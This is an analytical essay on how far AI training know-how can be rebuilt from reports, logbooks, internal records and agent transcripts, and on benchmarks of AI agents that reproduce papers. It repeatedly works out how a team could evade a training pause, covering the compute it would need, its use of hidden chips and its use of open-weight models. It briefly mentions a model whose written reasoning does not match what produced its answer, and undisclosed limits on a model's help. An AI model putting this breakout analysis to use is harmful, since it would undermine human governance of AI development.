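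Another of its warnings could save a newcomer a lot of confusion. It concerns machines that fail while a model is writing an answer during reinforcement learning. Restarting the unfinished answer from scratch, the obvious response, biases training towards short answers, because they are more likely to finish before a failure. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last one saved. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and it can be written down in a paragraph.

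The K2 Team gives the exact rule its software uses to detect trouble. Every half hour, a monitor checks the recent loss. If the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 on at least one, the run restarts from the last checkpoint before the problem. Late in the first phase of the largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and after a restart it jumped again at almost the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point. The run soon got stuck again and restarted from a single checkpoint more than 40 times before going back to an earlier one freed it.

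The team set no limit on such repeats because they alert an engineer, who decides how far to go back. No rule covers that decision, but the released logs record what happened after each of the 40 rollbacks on this run, so a patient reader might work out some of the judgement behind them.

Reports tend to include failed attempts when those failures explain a later success. The K2 Team recounts that one recipe for mathematical training made its smallest model's answers less varied, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Moonshot found that starting from a ready-made image component caused repeated instability, so it trained its own from scratch. Projects that a team abandoned entirely are much harder to find. Even the K2 release, which includes logs of 58 training runs, covers only runs of the six finished models. The small trials appear only as a few paragraphs of results. A successor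 could therefore spend months on an idea that several laboratories had already tried and dropped.

### Why the same things go missing

Competition gives a company reason to withhold whatever would most help a rival. That does not explain every choice, since DeepSeek releases its weights and exact settings but says little about its data, although the data may be the more valuable asset. Companies may also withhold data sources because of copyright. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its sources may give plaintiffs evidence for another lawsuit, while publishing a learning rate carries no such risk. The available evidence does not separate these motives, and a company could easily have both.

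Security concerns also discourage detail, since publishing the techniques that the RAND study found hard to guard makes them available to everyone. Companies leave failures unreported because describing a dead end properly takes time, earns little credit, and may help a competitor avoid the same mistake.

Wan and colleagues found that companies differ mostly in how much priority they give to transparency. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Google, and all five landed in the middle of the table. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Business customers may give companies a reason to seek one, since the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing their data, computing and other inputs.

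During a long pause, companies might be more willing to share their training recipes, because a recipe that nobody may legally use loses some of its commercial value. But lawsuits over old data could continue, and governments worried about breakout would have a stronger reason to keep the details secret.

### What trial and error could recover

A competent team could find many of the missing details for itself, and the batch-size study shows how little compute this can take. The K2 Team ran 54 trials, testing three small models with two batch sizes and nine learning rates. The team's figures imply models of very roughly 200 to 430 million parameters, each trained on 7 to 15 billion tokens. Together, the trials would have taken about 10^21 FLOP, around one two-thousandth of the large run and a tenth of the compute at which the MIRI draft would require permission for a single run. By the draft's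 estimate, 16 H100 chips could do all the trials in less than a day, though real runs would be slower.

Published rules can narrow the search further. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of active parameters:

η ≈ c / √N

Here η is the learning rate and N is the number of active parameters in billions. In the team's runs, c lies between 6.8 × 10^−4 and 8.6 × 10^−4. DeepSeek's models provide a rough outside check. DeepSeek used a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into parameter updates), but rescaled it so that the usual learning rates would carry over.

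| Model | Active parameters | Rate from the K2 rule | Rate DeepSeek used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^−4 | 2.7 × 10^−4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^−4 | 2.0 × 10^−4 |

The rule gives too low a value both times, by a factor of nearly two for the larger model. That is still quite a good starting point for a few trials. Reinforcement-learning settings can also be recovered, as the DAPO project showed in 2025 by working out details that DeepSeek had omitted from an earlier report.

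Data mixtures are harder, because the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. The K2 Team chose its mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full size instead of relying directly on small trials, and ended up with more web text. Methods for this are public, including the framework in *Olmix* (2026). The search requires training many small models, and a team won't know whether the prediction was right until the large run is well under way.

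Instability is even harder to study at small scale. The K2 Team trained four models on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The smallest, with 3.7 billion parameters, needed one rollback, the 7-billion model 43, the 32-billion model 13, and a 36-billion mixture-of-experts model five. A successor who had tested the recipe only on the smallest model would have had no reason to expect 43 rollbacks at the next size up.

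A fault in a large run need not ruin it, though. The deepest rollback on the K2 Team's largest run lost 4,217 of 450,000 steps, less than one percent, because the team had saved checkpoints often. The loss curves of the team's four models also had nearly the same shape after adjusting for scale, so even a newcomer could compare a large run with a published curve and notice early if it was going wrong.

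| Missing detail | How a new team could recover it | Largest run needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | Trials on small models, then extrapolation | Very small |
| Filters and data mixture | Many small models, plus a method of prediction | Small, with a risk of wrong predictions |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Building new ones, probably with AI help | Moderate, starting from an existing capable model |
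| Cures for instability | Starting the large run and responding to faults | Full size |
| Licensed and private data | Finding substitutes | None would recover it |

During a pause, a team could legally recover the omitted details that take little compute to work out, before any breakout attempt. It could not study faults that appear only in runs above the MIRI draft's limit until it broke the rules or the pause ended, so of everything the reports omit, these faults are the most likely to add to breakout time.

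### Publication practice in 2025 and 2026

Closed developers became less cooperative in 2025. Only 30 percent of the companies contacted for Stanford CRFM's index agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before. Meta's score on the index fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The scores describe older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic's 2026 card runs to hundreds of pages but reveals almost nothing about how the model was trained. Anthropic followed it in September with another card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

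The fully open record grew in the same period. In late 2025, Ettinger, Miranda and colleagues released every stage, checkpoint and piece of data behind the *Olmo 3* models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists the training logs as part of that release. Ai2, the nonprofit behind the models, added open software for training large mixture-of-experts models in October 2026. The K2 Team's November release covered the whole development of six models, after a previous release that covered a single base model.

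Chinese open-weight developers took a middle course, publishing more of their engineering but not their data. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's inventory of the July 2026 release, counts six code repositories under permissive licences, including the sandbox platform used for reinforcement learning. The weights have a stricter licence. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged the US Congress that month not to restrict open models prematurely.

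Anthropic has also begun to limit how much its models help others work out what published reports leave out. In a passage of the June card that a reader quoted on Hacker News, the company says it made Claude less effective at frontier model development work, such as building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure. The user gets no sign of this, so a new team that relied on such a model to interpret old records might receive poor advice without knowing it. The team could instead use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because developers can't add restrictions to copies people have already downloaded.

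## What training logbooks, playbooks and internal records preserve

Engineers learn to handle faults in a full-size training run mostly by dealing with them, and little of that experience reaches published reports. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long guide to training a language model, criticizes papers for showing only what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection", and leaving out the late-night debugging. Training logbooks preserve some of this debugging because people write them during the run.

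Developers have released very few logbooks. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) listed six in February 2024, one of which was a section of a paper. The best known is the 114-page logbook of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in late 2021 and early 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released it partly to show outsiders how much human work a run takes when the machines or the training become unstable, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022).

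### Thirty-four days of computing in two months

Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 A100 chips for three months. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, according to Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, a set of unofficial notes on a workshop where one of the engineers, Susan Zhang, spoke. The final run took about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that they used 992 chips, each performing up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed the computation would take

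4.3 × 10^23 / (992 × 147 × 10^12) ≈ 2.95 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 34 days

The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 calendar days, though Zhang has given its length as 56. Depending on which length is used, it averaged 54 to 61 percent of its best possible speed and lost 22 to 29 days to problems.

The chips were idle for only part of that time. The rest was lost when they ran below top speed or when a return to an earlier checkpoint discarded finished work. The logbook lists the cost of idle machines as $2,500 an hour. If that covers the whole cluster, which would be about $2.50 per chip, the lost weeks cost between $1.3 million and $1.7 million.

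A team that lost time at the same rate on the 10,000-chip run described earlier would need about seven months instead of four. An inexperienced team today would not necessarily lose that much time, because software can now do much of what once took skill in restarting a run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it counted 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and software recovered from 99 percent of them. A new team could inherit such software if it still worked.

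### From symptom to decision

Before OPT's main run, the team ran trials on a smaller model, and the loss fell for the wrong reason. The team's processing had added extra escape characters, such as backslashes, to the text, and the model lowered its loss by predicting them. Anyone who saw the saved loss curves without reading the notes would think the trials had gone well.

Hardware faults were the most routine problem. When a fault stopped the run, the engineers tested the machines, removed any that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. They replaced over 100 machines in two months. The run needed about 124 at a time, assuming each held the usual eight chips.

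The log entries on these faults are terse. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes built around the OPT logbook, quotes one that reads "We need to swap out 68." The entry records the decision to replace machine 68 but not the symptom, which no successor will need to know. The failure rate is more useful, because a successor can use it to decide how many spares to keep.

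Reasons matter more when the loss diverges, meaning it climbs and doesn't come back down. The team stored the model's weights in FP16, a 16-bit number format with a narrow range, in which very small corrections to the model round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor before calculating the corrections, and reduced the factor whenever a number grew too large for the format. The engineers noticed that divergences tended to coincide with the factor collapsing to zero and with a jump in the values in the model's last layer.

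They never established what caused what, but they drew a rule from the pattern. They went back to a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's values would fall, then resumed training at a lower learning rate. A newcomer could follow that rule without understanding it.

The record is weaker on how far to lower the learning rate. The team meant to follow GPT-3's published settings as closely as possible, yet it started the final run at 12 × 10^−5, twice GPT-3's rate. It later cut the rate from 9 to 6 × 10^−5 and noted that this was to match GPT-3. In the list of restarts that Zhang later presented, the next values are 5.4, 4.0, 6.0 again, 4.5 and 3.0, with no reasons given. A successor could copy the sequence but would not know whether 4.0 was better than 4.5 or was just what somebody tried first.

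Teague's notes help explain the gap. The team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate. It logged the outcomes more reliably than the arguments.

The clearest difference between log and paper concerns the optimiser. The paper says only in a parenthesis that the team switched from AdamW, a standard optimiser, to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), saw progress level off quickly, and switched back. In the fuller account, the engineers first imitated SGD by changing AdamW's settings, but after six restarts they found that one of the changes had never taken effect, which made the results worthless. When they tried real SGD, a bug disabled another setting and the learning rate was probably too low. Someone who had read only the paper would rule out SGD without knowing that it never had a fair test.

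Readers in a Hacker News forum discussion disagreed about how much the logbook could teach. One, nharada, called it "the true secret sauce" because nobody really publishes such tricks. Another asked for highlights and got the reply "Honestly, no."

Parts of the OPT logs are also out of date. The team overlooked bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range, which its chips supported. Later developers widely adopted bfloat16, so they have little use for OPT's rules about the scale factor. Zhang told a Stanford audience in 2023 that experience with faults on A100s would not carry over to the H100, and that engineers would have to start their trial and error again. This matters less to a violator with hidden chips from before the pause, since the old logs would describe the hardware it was using.

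### Chronicles, playbooks and open runs

BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, produced a fuller record a few months after OPT. It began training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in March 2022 and expected the run to take three to four months (BigScience, 2022). The run used 384 A100s, with 32 more in reserve. The group had already trained a 104-billion-parameter model with unusually wide layers to learn how to deal with instability. BigScience uploaded the logs hourly during training and also published notes from the researchers' weekly meetings. Those notes are likely to contain the kind of arguments that OPT's engineers had aloud.

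Hugging Face's playbook, published in October 2025, was written after the team had trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The team chose to tell an organised story instead of listing everything they did. Readers learn the cause of each fault as well as the symptom, but they have to rely on the team's choice of what was worth telling.

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises two of the faults, which show why that helps. Training kept slowing down, even when the data was on local storage, because the program that fed data to the chips built an index that grew during training and overloaded the shared memory. The team replaced it with an older, proven program.

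The second fault was harder to see because nothing had crashed, but after a trillion tokens the model was worse than the team expected. The software was splitting matrices across several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism, and had given these chips the same random seed when each should have had its own. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from the beginning, discarding about 9 percent of the planned run.

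Four years earlier, OPT's engineers had wasted several early runs on a bug in their own tensor-parallel code. That bug was different, so the logbook could not have provided the fix, but it gave a good reason to test the tensor-parallel code first.

Finding such things out takes a lot of compute. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run. With a good record, successors need not repeat all of this work, and there is some evidence that they can use one. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher with a single machine reproduced the main stages of post-training in weeks, from a recipe modelled on SmolLM3's. That researcher had the advantage of working while the tools were current.

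National laboratories write such guides too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of slides on lessons from its supercomputers, explains how to get files onto thousands of machines before a job starts. If every machine copies from one source, the wait grows in proportion to the number of machines. Argonne lets each machine that has finished copying serve up to eight others. In an ideal case, 4,096 machines would have their files after four rounds of copying, compared with 512 rounds if a single source served eight at a time. A newcomer with a large cluster would run into this problem almost immediately, but it is unlikely to be the subject of a research paper.

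Other projects preserve material that lets later researchers investigate questions the original team may never have considered. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* uses saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to look for what had made its training unstable. It identifies two possible causes: shrinking values in the layer that represents each token, and a few extreme values that emerged in the early layers.

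Marin, an open project that Stanford researchers launched in 2025, records why it runs each experiment. Its researchers open a public page for each one, state what they want to find out before they run it, and attach the code and results. The original aim stays on the page even if the experiment fails, which guards against hindsight.

The table compares the scale of these runs. Except for OPT's, the computation figures are estimates from the number of parameters and tokens.

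| Run | Parameters | Computation (FLOP) | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 175 billion | 4.3 × 10^23 | Dated faults, restarts and decisions |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion | About 4 × 10^23 | Hourly logs, a trial run on instability, meeting notes |
| OLMo 7B, 2024 | 7 billion | About 10^23 | Checkpoints for later study |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | 3 billion | About 2 × 10^23 | Causes and fixes, explained afterwards |
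| Marin 8B, 2025 | 8 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | Aims stated before each experiment |

All five fall in the range that the MIRI draft would allow with approval, so these logs would be most useful for runs that people would still know how to do. The K2-Horizon logs are more valuable because some cover runs above the draft's limit.

Frontier models are trained on much larger clusters than OPT and BLOOM were. Meta went from 24,000 chips for Llama 3 to more than 100,000, spread over several buildings, for Llama 4, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta's network engineers. The engineers had to deal with network congestion, badly managed buffers and inconsistent firmware. A log from a cluster a hundredth of that size offers little help with such problems. OPT and BLOOM also used every parameter for every token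 and had no reinforcement learning stage, so their logs contain nothing about routers, graders or sandboxes.

### What the laboratories keep

Frontier developers presumably know the answers to many questions that outsiders can only guess at, such as why Llama 4 disappointed people. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* repeats a rumour that the cause was the router in its mixture-of-experts design, which let each sub-network choose its tokens. This method keeps the sub-networks evenly busy, but the choice may depend on words that come later in the text, in which case the model learns from information it won't have when it writes. The public record has only this rumour, but Meta's internal records could probably settle the matter.

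Different internal records capture different parts of a decision. An experiment tracker automatically stores each run's settings, results and software versions, but it may treat every restart as a separate run. OPT's final run had reached number 12.53 by the last of the learning-rate cuts above. The code history shows who changed a line and when. It could show exactly when OPT's engineers lowered the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3, for instance, but would give the reason only if somebody had written it in a message. Incident reports usually cover faults serious enough to stop work. The reasoning behind smaller choices is more likely to be scattered across chat threads or to have only been spoken.

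Laboratories have said little publicly about how complete these records are. The best account is Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories. It advises teams to avoid information silos but says they are partly inevitable, because the best employees hold so much of the know-how. It also recommends putting a small team in one room, which speeds up the work but probably means people write less down.

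Interconnects describes Tülu 3, an open post-training project at Ai2 that ran from July to November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from its own experiments, and recorded the details of each. The result had more than 20 authors, but two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach afterwards. As a rule of thumb, pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat work that others have documented extensively.

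Good documents would let a new team move very fast if that ratio held after a long pause, but the rule describes engineers who are in practice and can ask colleagues for help. Even the Tülu team, which had built earlier versions, would have cut about a month from the four it took if it had been working on nothing else all year, and a pause could cause a longer delay.

Hugging Face's guide estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which suggests that tools and documents have already replaced a lot of skilled labour. But it also calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and predicts that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. A team that trained nothing for a decade would have only the documents to learn from.

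### What AI agents leave behind

AI agents are taking over more of the research, and an agent that runs an experiment usually leaves a transcript of its instructions, the commands it ran, the errors it met and its comments. Failed attempts are automatically recorded as fully as successful ones. Abandoned experiments are among the largest gaps in published reports, so an archive of these transcripts could be the best record of dead ends any laboratory has had.

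It would also be enormous. If 1,000 agents each produced a million tokens of transcript a day, they would write 365 billion tokens in a year, slightly more than all of BLOOM's training data. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 25 working years to read a single day's output.

A model could read the year's archive much faster. Reading takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would need about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, 16 H100s could do that in under four weeks, though in practice it would take longer. A violator could manage that much computation, so the archive's size is a weak reason to expect it to be useless.

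Identifying the decisive reason is harder than reading all the records. A successor who searched OPT's records for SGD might find six restarts and their results but miss the later remark that those results were invalid. A transcript archive would contain thousands of confident explanations and only a few corrections that overturned some of them. A searcher can look for contradictions, but some mistakes are never corrected because the team moves on before anyone notices them.

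Some reasons for decisions would be missing from the transcripts. If two researchers decide over lunch to drop an approach, the agent's transcript may begin with an instruction to try something else. An agent's explanation can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer. And a company may delete old transcripts to save storage or to protect secrets and customers' data, so the most complete record of the work could be among the first things deleted.

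The course notes on OPT recommend the much smaller remedy of adding at least a short note to each important run to explain why somebody changed a setting or stopped the run early. An agent could draft these notes from its transcript the same day, and the researcher who made the decision could correct them in a few minutes. Ten years into a pause, an agent could still draft the notes, but the researcher might not be available to correct them.

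## Experiments in rebuilding from documents

Researchers can test what successors could do without the original team by giving newcomers the documents but no access to the veterans. The best-known experiment of this kind concerned nuclear weapons. Machine-learning researchers have since run several more, and in the recent ones the newcomer is an AI model.

### A bomb on paper

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the three physicists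 had studied subjects such as liquid helium and had no training in several fields that weapons designers rely on.

They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory to run calculations and experiments, as long as the staff used only methods from the open literature. All contact with the committee overseeing the work had to be in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer through a facial expression. According to James Frank, who edited the project's reports, the committee answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, even when the questioners were heading in the wrong direction.

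Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, and the laboratory then calculated how the device would have performed. The project took about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documents. Any government that pays departing AI engineers to document their work should probably expect a similarly large effort.

The rules excluded engineering and manufacture, so nobody built anything. They also excluded producing nuclear material, which the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the declassified papers, still considers the main barrier to getting a bomb.

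Livermore declared the experiment a success. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the designers that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The historian Alex Wellerstein is not convinced, as he explains in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). The censors removed nearly everything that would settle the question, but fragments of the laboratory's review survive. They show that the reviewers' detailed calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures, and that the reviewers thought the designers were too confident about the expected yield. Wellerstein's hunch is that the explosion would have been fairly small, if there was one at all.

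The experiment is good evidence that newcomers can produce a detailed design from library sources, but weaker evidence that the design would have worked as they expected. Wellerstein argues that American and Soviet designers could trust their predictions only because they had thousands of test explosions to check them against. A team breaking a training pause would have less of this problem, because it could test its recipe by training the model.

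Frank put the newcomers in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Skilled staff ran their calculations, so they got reliable answers that drew on some of the laboratory's expertise, even though nobody gave them advice. They also knew that a bomb was possible. In an interview quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Dobson called this their big advantage over the physicists of the 1940s.

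### One programmer and 255 papers

Machine-learning researchers can go beyond a paper design and run their code to see whether it works. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) analysed his own attempts to reimplement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, many of them made while he was building a software library. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 percent. One success took him four and a half years of intermittent work.

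Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with whether he succeeded. He succeeded more often when authors specified their settings and when they included more tables, which gave him exact numbers to aim for. He succeeded less often with papers that had many equations per page. Pseudocode, an outline of a program in something between English and code, helped when it was detailed enough to resemble real code, but he failed more often when it was a terse list of steps.

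Readability was the strongest predictor of whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He measured it by how many times he had to read the paper before he had a complete implementation, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. The finding is partly circular, because a simple method needs fewer readings and is also easier to implement correctly.

A paper's age made no difference, although the oldest dated from 1984. This is encouraging for anyone relying on an archive, but Raff worked in favorable conditions. Most of the papers came from 2000 or later, he had modern tools, and he could consult lecture notes for the well-known algorithms. After a long pause in training, newcomers might have to work without a community that still taught the basics.

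Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, even though he had access to one. He suggests that either the software for distributed work was immature or authors left out details about how they connected the machines and scheduled jobs, but he couldn't tell which. Better software has since partly removed the first obstacle, but AI companies' technical reports also leave out such details.

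Raff also wrote to the authors of 50 papers, usually to clear up something the paper had left vague. When an author replied, he succeeded in 22 cases out of 26. When nobody replied, he succeeded in one out of 24. This is the nearest thing in the study to a measure of what veterans are worth, and it allows a rough estimate of what would happen without them. Among the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact, he reproduced 139. If he had reproduced the other 50 at the rate he managed when nobody replied, his total would have been

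139 + 50 × (1/24) ≈ 141 papers, or 55 percent

instead of 63.5. So even for a reader who could ask nobody, most of the papers would have been enough. The true loss may be smaller than this estimate suggests, because authors who answer letters may also write clearer papers. All the figures come from one man with his own interests and habits, and Raff did not keep a record of why individual attempts failed.

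### AI agents as readers

In 2025, researchers began testing whether AI agents could do what Raff had done. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to reproduce the results by writing and running all the code themselves, without using the authors' code. The team at OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the 20 replications into 8,316 small requirements. A separate AI model marked each requirement as met or not, and the score was the weighted share of requirements met.

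Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, at 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent, and the other four models scored less than 10 percent. Most of the agents often stopped early, saying they had finished or were stuck. When Starace and colleagues prevented o1 from stopping early and prompted it to work in small steps, its score rose to 24.4 percent.

For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards machine-learning doctorates. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but then it mostly stopped improving, and the people passed it after about a day.

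In a cheaper version of the test, the marker reads the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4 percent on this version, which suggests that a model can write code that looks right much more easily than it can get the result. Both versions slightly overstate how much can be rebuilt from the papers alone, since the agents also received clarifications from the papers' authors. A team working years into a pause would have only the clarifications someone had thought to write down.

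These scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a leaderboard page, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5 percent, and Moonshot has since released the more capable Kimi K3. The page doesn't show which version of the test was used, so scores could have risen by as little as half or could have tripled since 2025.

A second benchmark is closer to the work of training a language model. It builds on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, and they published the code behind each record. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave an agent the code for one record and asked it to match the next. They scored it by the fraction of the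 speedup it recovered:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the old record is ten minutes, the new one eight, and the agent's program takes nine, the agent has recovered half.

Zhao and colleagues varied the hints they gave agents, which makes their experiment useful for judging documents. An agent could receive pseudocode for the improvement, a description in plain words, a miniature paper, some combination of these, or nothing. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speedup on average. The table shows the average percentage recovered with hints, using the search method that did best overall.

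| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43 | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| Plain description | 17 | 7 | 16 | 14 |
| Miniature paper | 25 | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Pseudocode and description | 37 | 24 | 19 | 9 |
| All three | 46 | 41 | 26 | 20 |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini far more than prose did, but R1 did slightly better with the miniature paper and gained most from having everything. More documentation could also hurt performance. One record depended on a new software module, and both models did slightly worse when the researchers gave them a blog post explaining it with examples.

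The most worrying result for a successor team is that o3-mini did worse when it had to build on its own work. In this test, it received all three hints for each task but started from the program it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third. When it started from the correct code instead, it could recover about 60 percent of the second speedup. Mistakes in its earlier programs carried over and undermined later steps, and rebuilding a full training recipe takes many more steps.

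AI agents have improved greatly since then. No newer scores on the same 19 tasks are available, but agents now compete in the speedrun itself. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to reduce the number of training steps by changing mainly the optimiser and its settings. In about 10,000 runs, both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus got down to 2,930.

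Prime Intellect later repeated the exercise with newer models and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the rest. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked all resembled published ones. This matters less for a team rebuilding a known recipe, which mostly needs known ideas. With no internet, the agents must have drawn on what they had learned in training, so a capable model can preserve some of the know-how itself as well as help a team use written records.

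Both benchmarks use published work, and Zhao and colleagues warn that later models may have memorised the solutions. That would spoil the benchmarks as tests of reasoning, but it wouldn't matter to a violator of a pause whether the model had worked out a technique or remembered it. Memory would help less with a company's internal documents, which no public model should have seen, so a high score on published papers could exaggerate how well an agent would do with those documents.

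### Recovering what authors leave out

The benchmarks of 2025 mainly gave the agent a description and measured how well it did. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which missing details an agent can recover, and from where. They built a system, PaperRepro, around a definition of tacit knowledge that borrows Collins's three labels. They started from all the decisions a programmer must make to implement a paper and considered what an agent would need to get each one right.

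| What the agent has | What it can now settle | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | Whatever the authors made clear | Not tacit |
| Also the text and code of papers it cites | Which parts to reuse or adapt | Relational |
| Also the results of running its own attempt | Choices that show up as errors or poor scores, such as training schedules | Somatic |
| Also code and results from the wider field | Conventions, such as the usual way to prepare data | Collective |

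In symbols, the tacit knowledge behind a paper is the set

K = { φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬_A φ and R₃ ⊢_A φ }

Here Φ contains all the decisions, φ is one of them, R₀ is the paper alone, and R₃ is everything in the table's last row. The expression R ⊢_A φ means agent A can correctly settle φ using R, and the crossed-out symbol means it can't.

This meaning is narrower than the one Collins intended. It excludes any decision that can't be settled even with all the resources, so all tacit knowledge is recoverable by definition. It also uses "somatic", which for Collins referred to the body, to mean whatever a programmer learns by running the code. But it makes the idea testable, because a researcher can take away one resource and measure how much worse the agent does.

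PaperRepro first ranks the papers that the target paper cites and keeps the few most relevant. It sorts their code into parts it can reuse and parts it must adapt, then writes whatever is missing. In two of the fields that Li and colleagues tested, more than 70 percent of the code in the first draft came from earlier papers. The agent then runs the draft, reads the errors and scores, and makes repairs. Finally, it consults advice distilled from reproducing 191 other papers. The system keeps a piece of advice only if it recurs across similar papers and improves results on a separate set.

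Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 papers from 2025 or later, so that the underlying model was less likely to have seen them. The papers covered recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. The measure was the gap between the score P of the authors' code and the score P̂ of the agent's:

gap = |P − P̂| / max(P, P̂)

If the official program scores 0.80 and the agent's scores 0.72, the gap is 10 percent. Code that does not run counts as a gap of 100 percent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent, ranging from 3.27 percent on long-term forecasting to 25.44 percent on spotting anomalies. Across the same ten tasks, the best earlier system averaged 34.72 percent and a simple general-purpose agent averaged almost 80 percent. All of them used Claude Opus 4.5.

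Removing the cycle of running and repairing widened the gap most, from about 10 percent to about 50 percent in the two fields where the team tested this. Without the advice from other papers the gap was 37 to 39 percent, and without the analysis of related code it was 22 to 25 percent. So the agent used trial and error to recover much of what the authors had left out, which it could do only because each trial took few resources.

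Some of the advice also transferred between models: a collection compiled with a smaller open-weight model still improved the results of larger ones. The collection put knowledge that had been spread across many programs into a file that any agent could read. During a pause, somebody could compile the same kind of file from old training code.

The 10 percent figure should be read with care. While making repairs, the agent can measure how far its score is from the one in the paper. A program can also reach the right score by a different method. Human experts gave PaperRepro's code an average of 8.49 out of 10 for completeness and faithfulness to the papers, compared with 6.23 for the best earlier system, so the code matched the papers well but not exactly. None of the tasks involved pretraining a large language model.

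### The same archive with a better reader

In all these tests, the result depended heavily on which AI agent read the documents. On PaperBench, models given the same 20 papers and the same setup scored between 2.6 and 21.0 percent. In the last comparison, even the model was the same, and a better way of organising its work cut the gap from almost 80 percent to 10. PaperRepro also used documents other than the paper, but these were already public.

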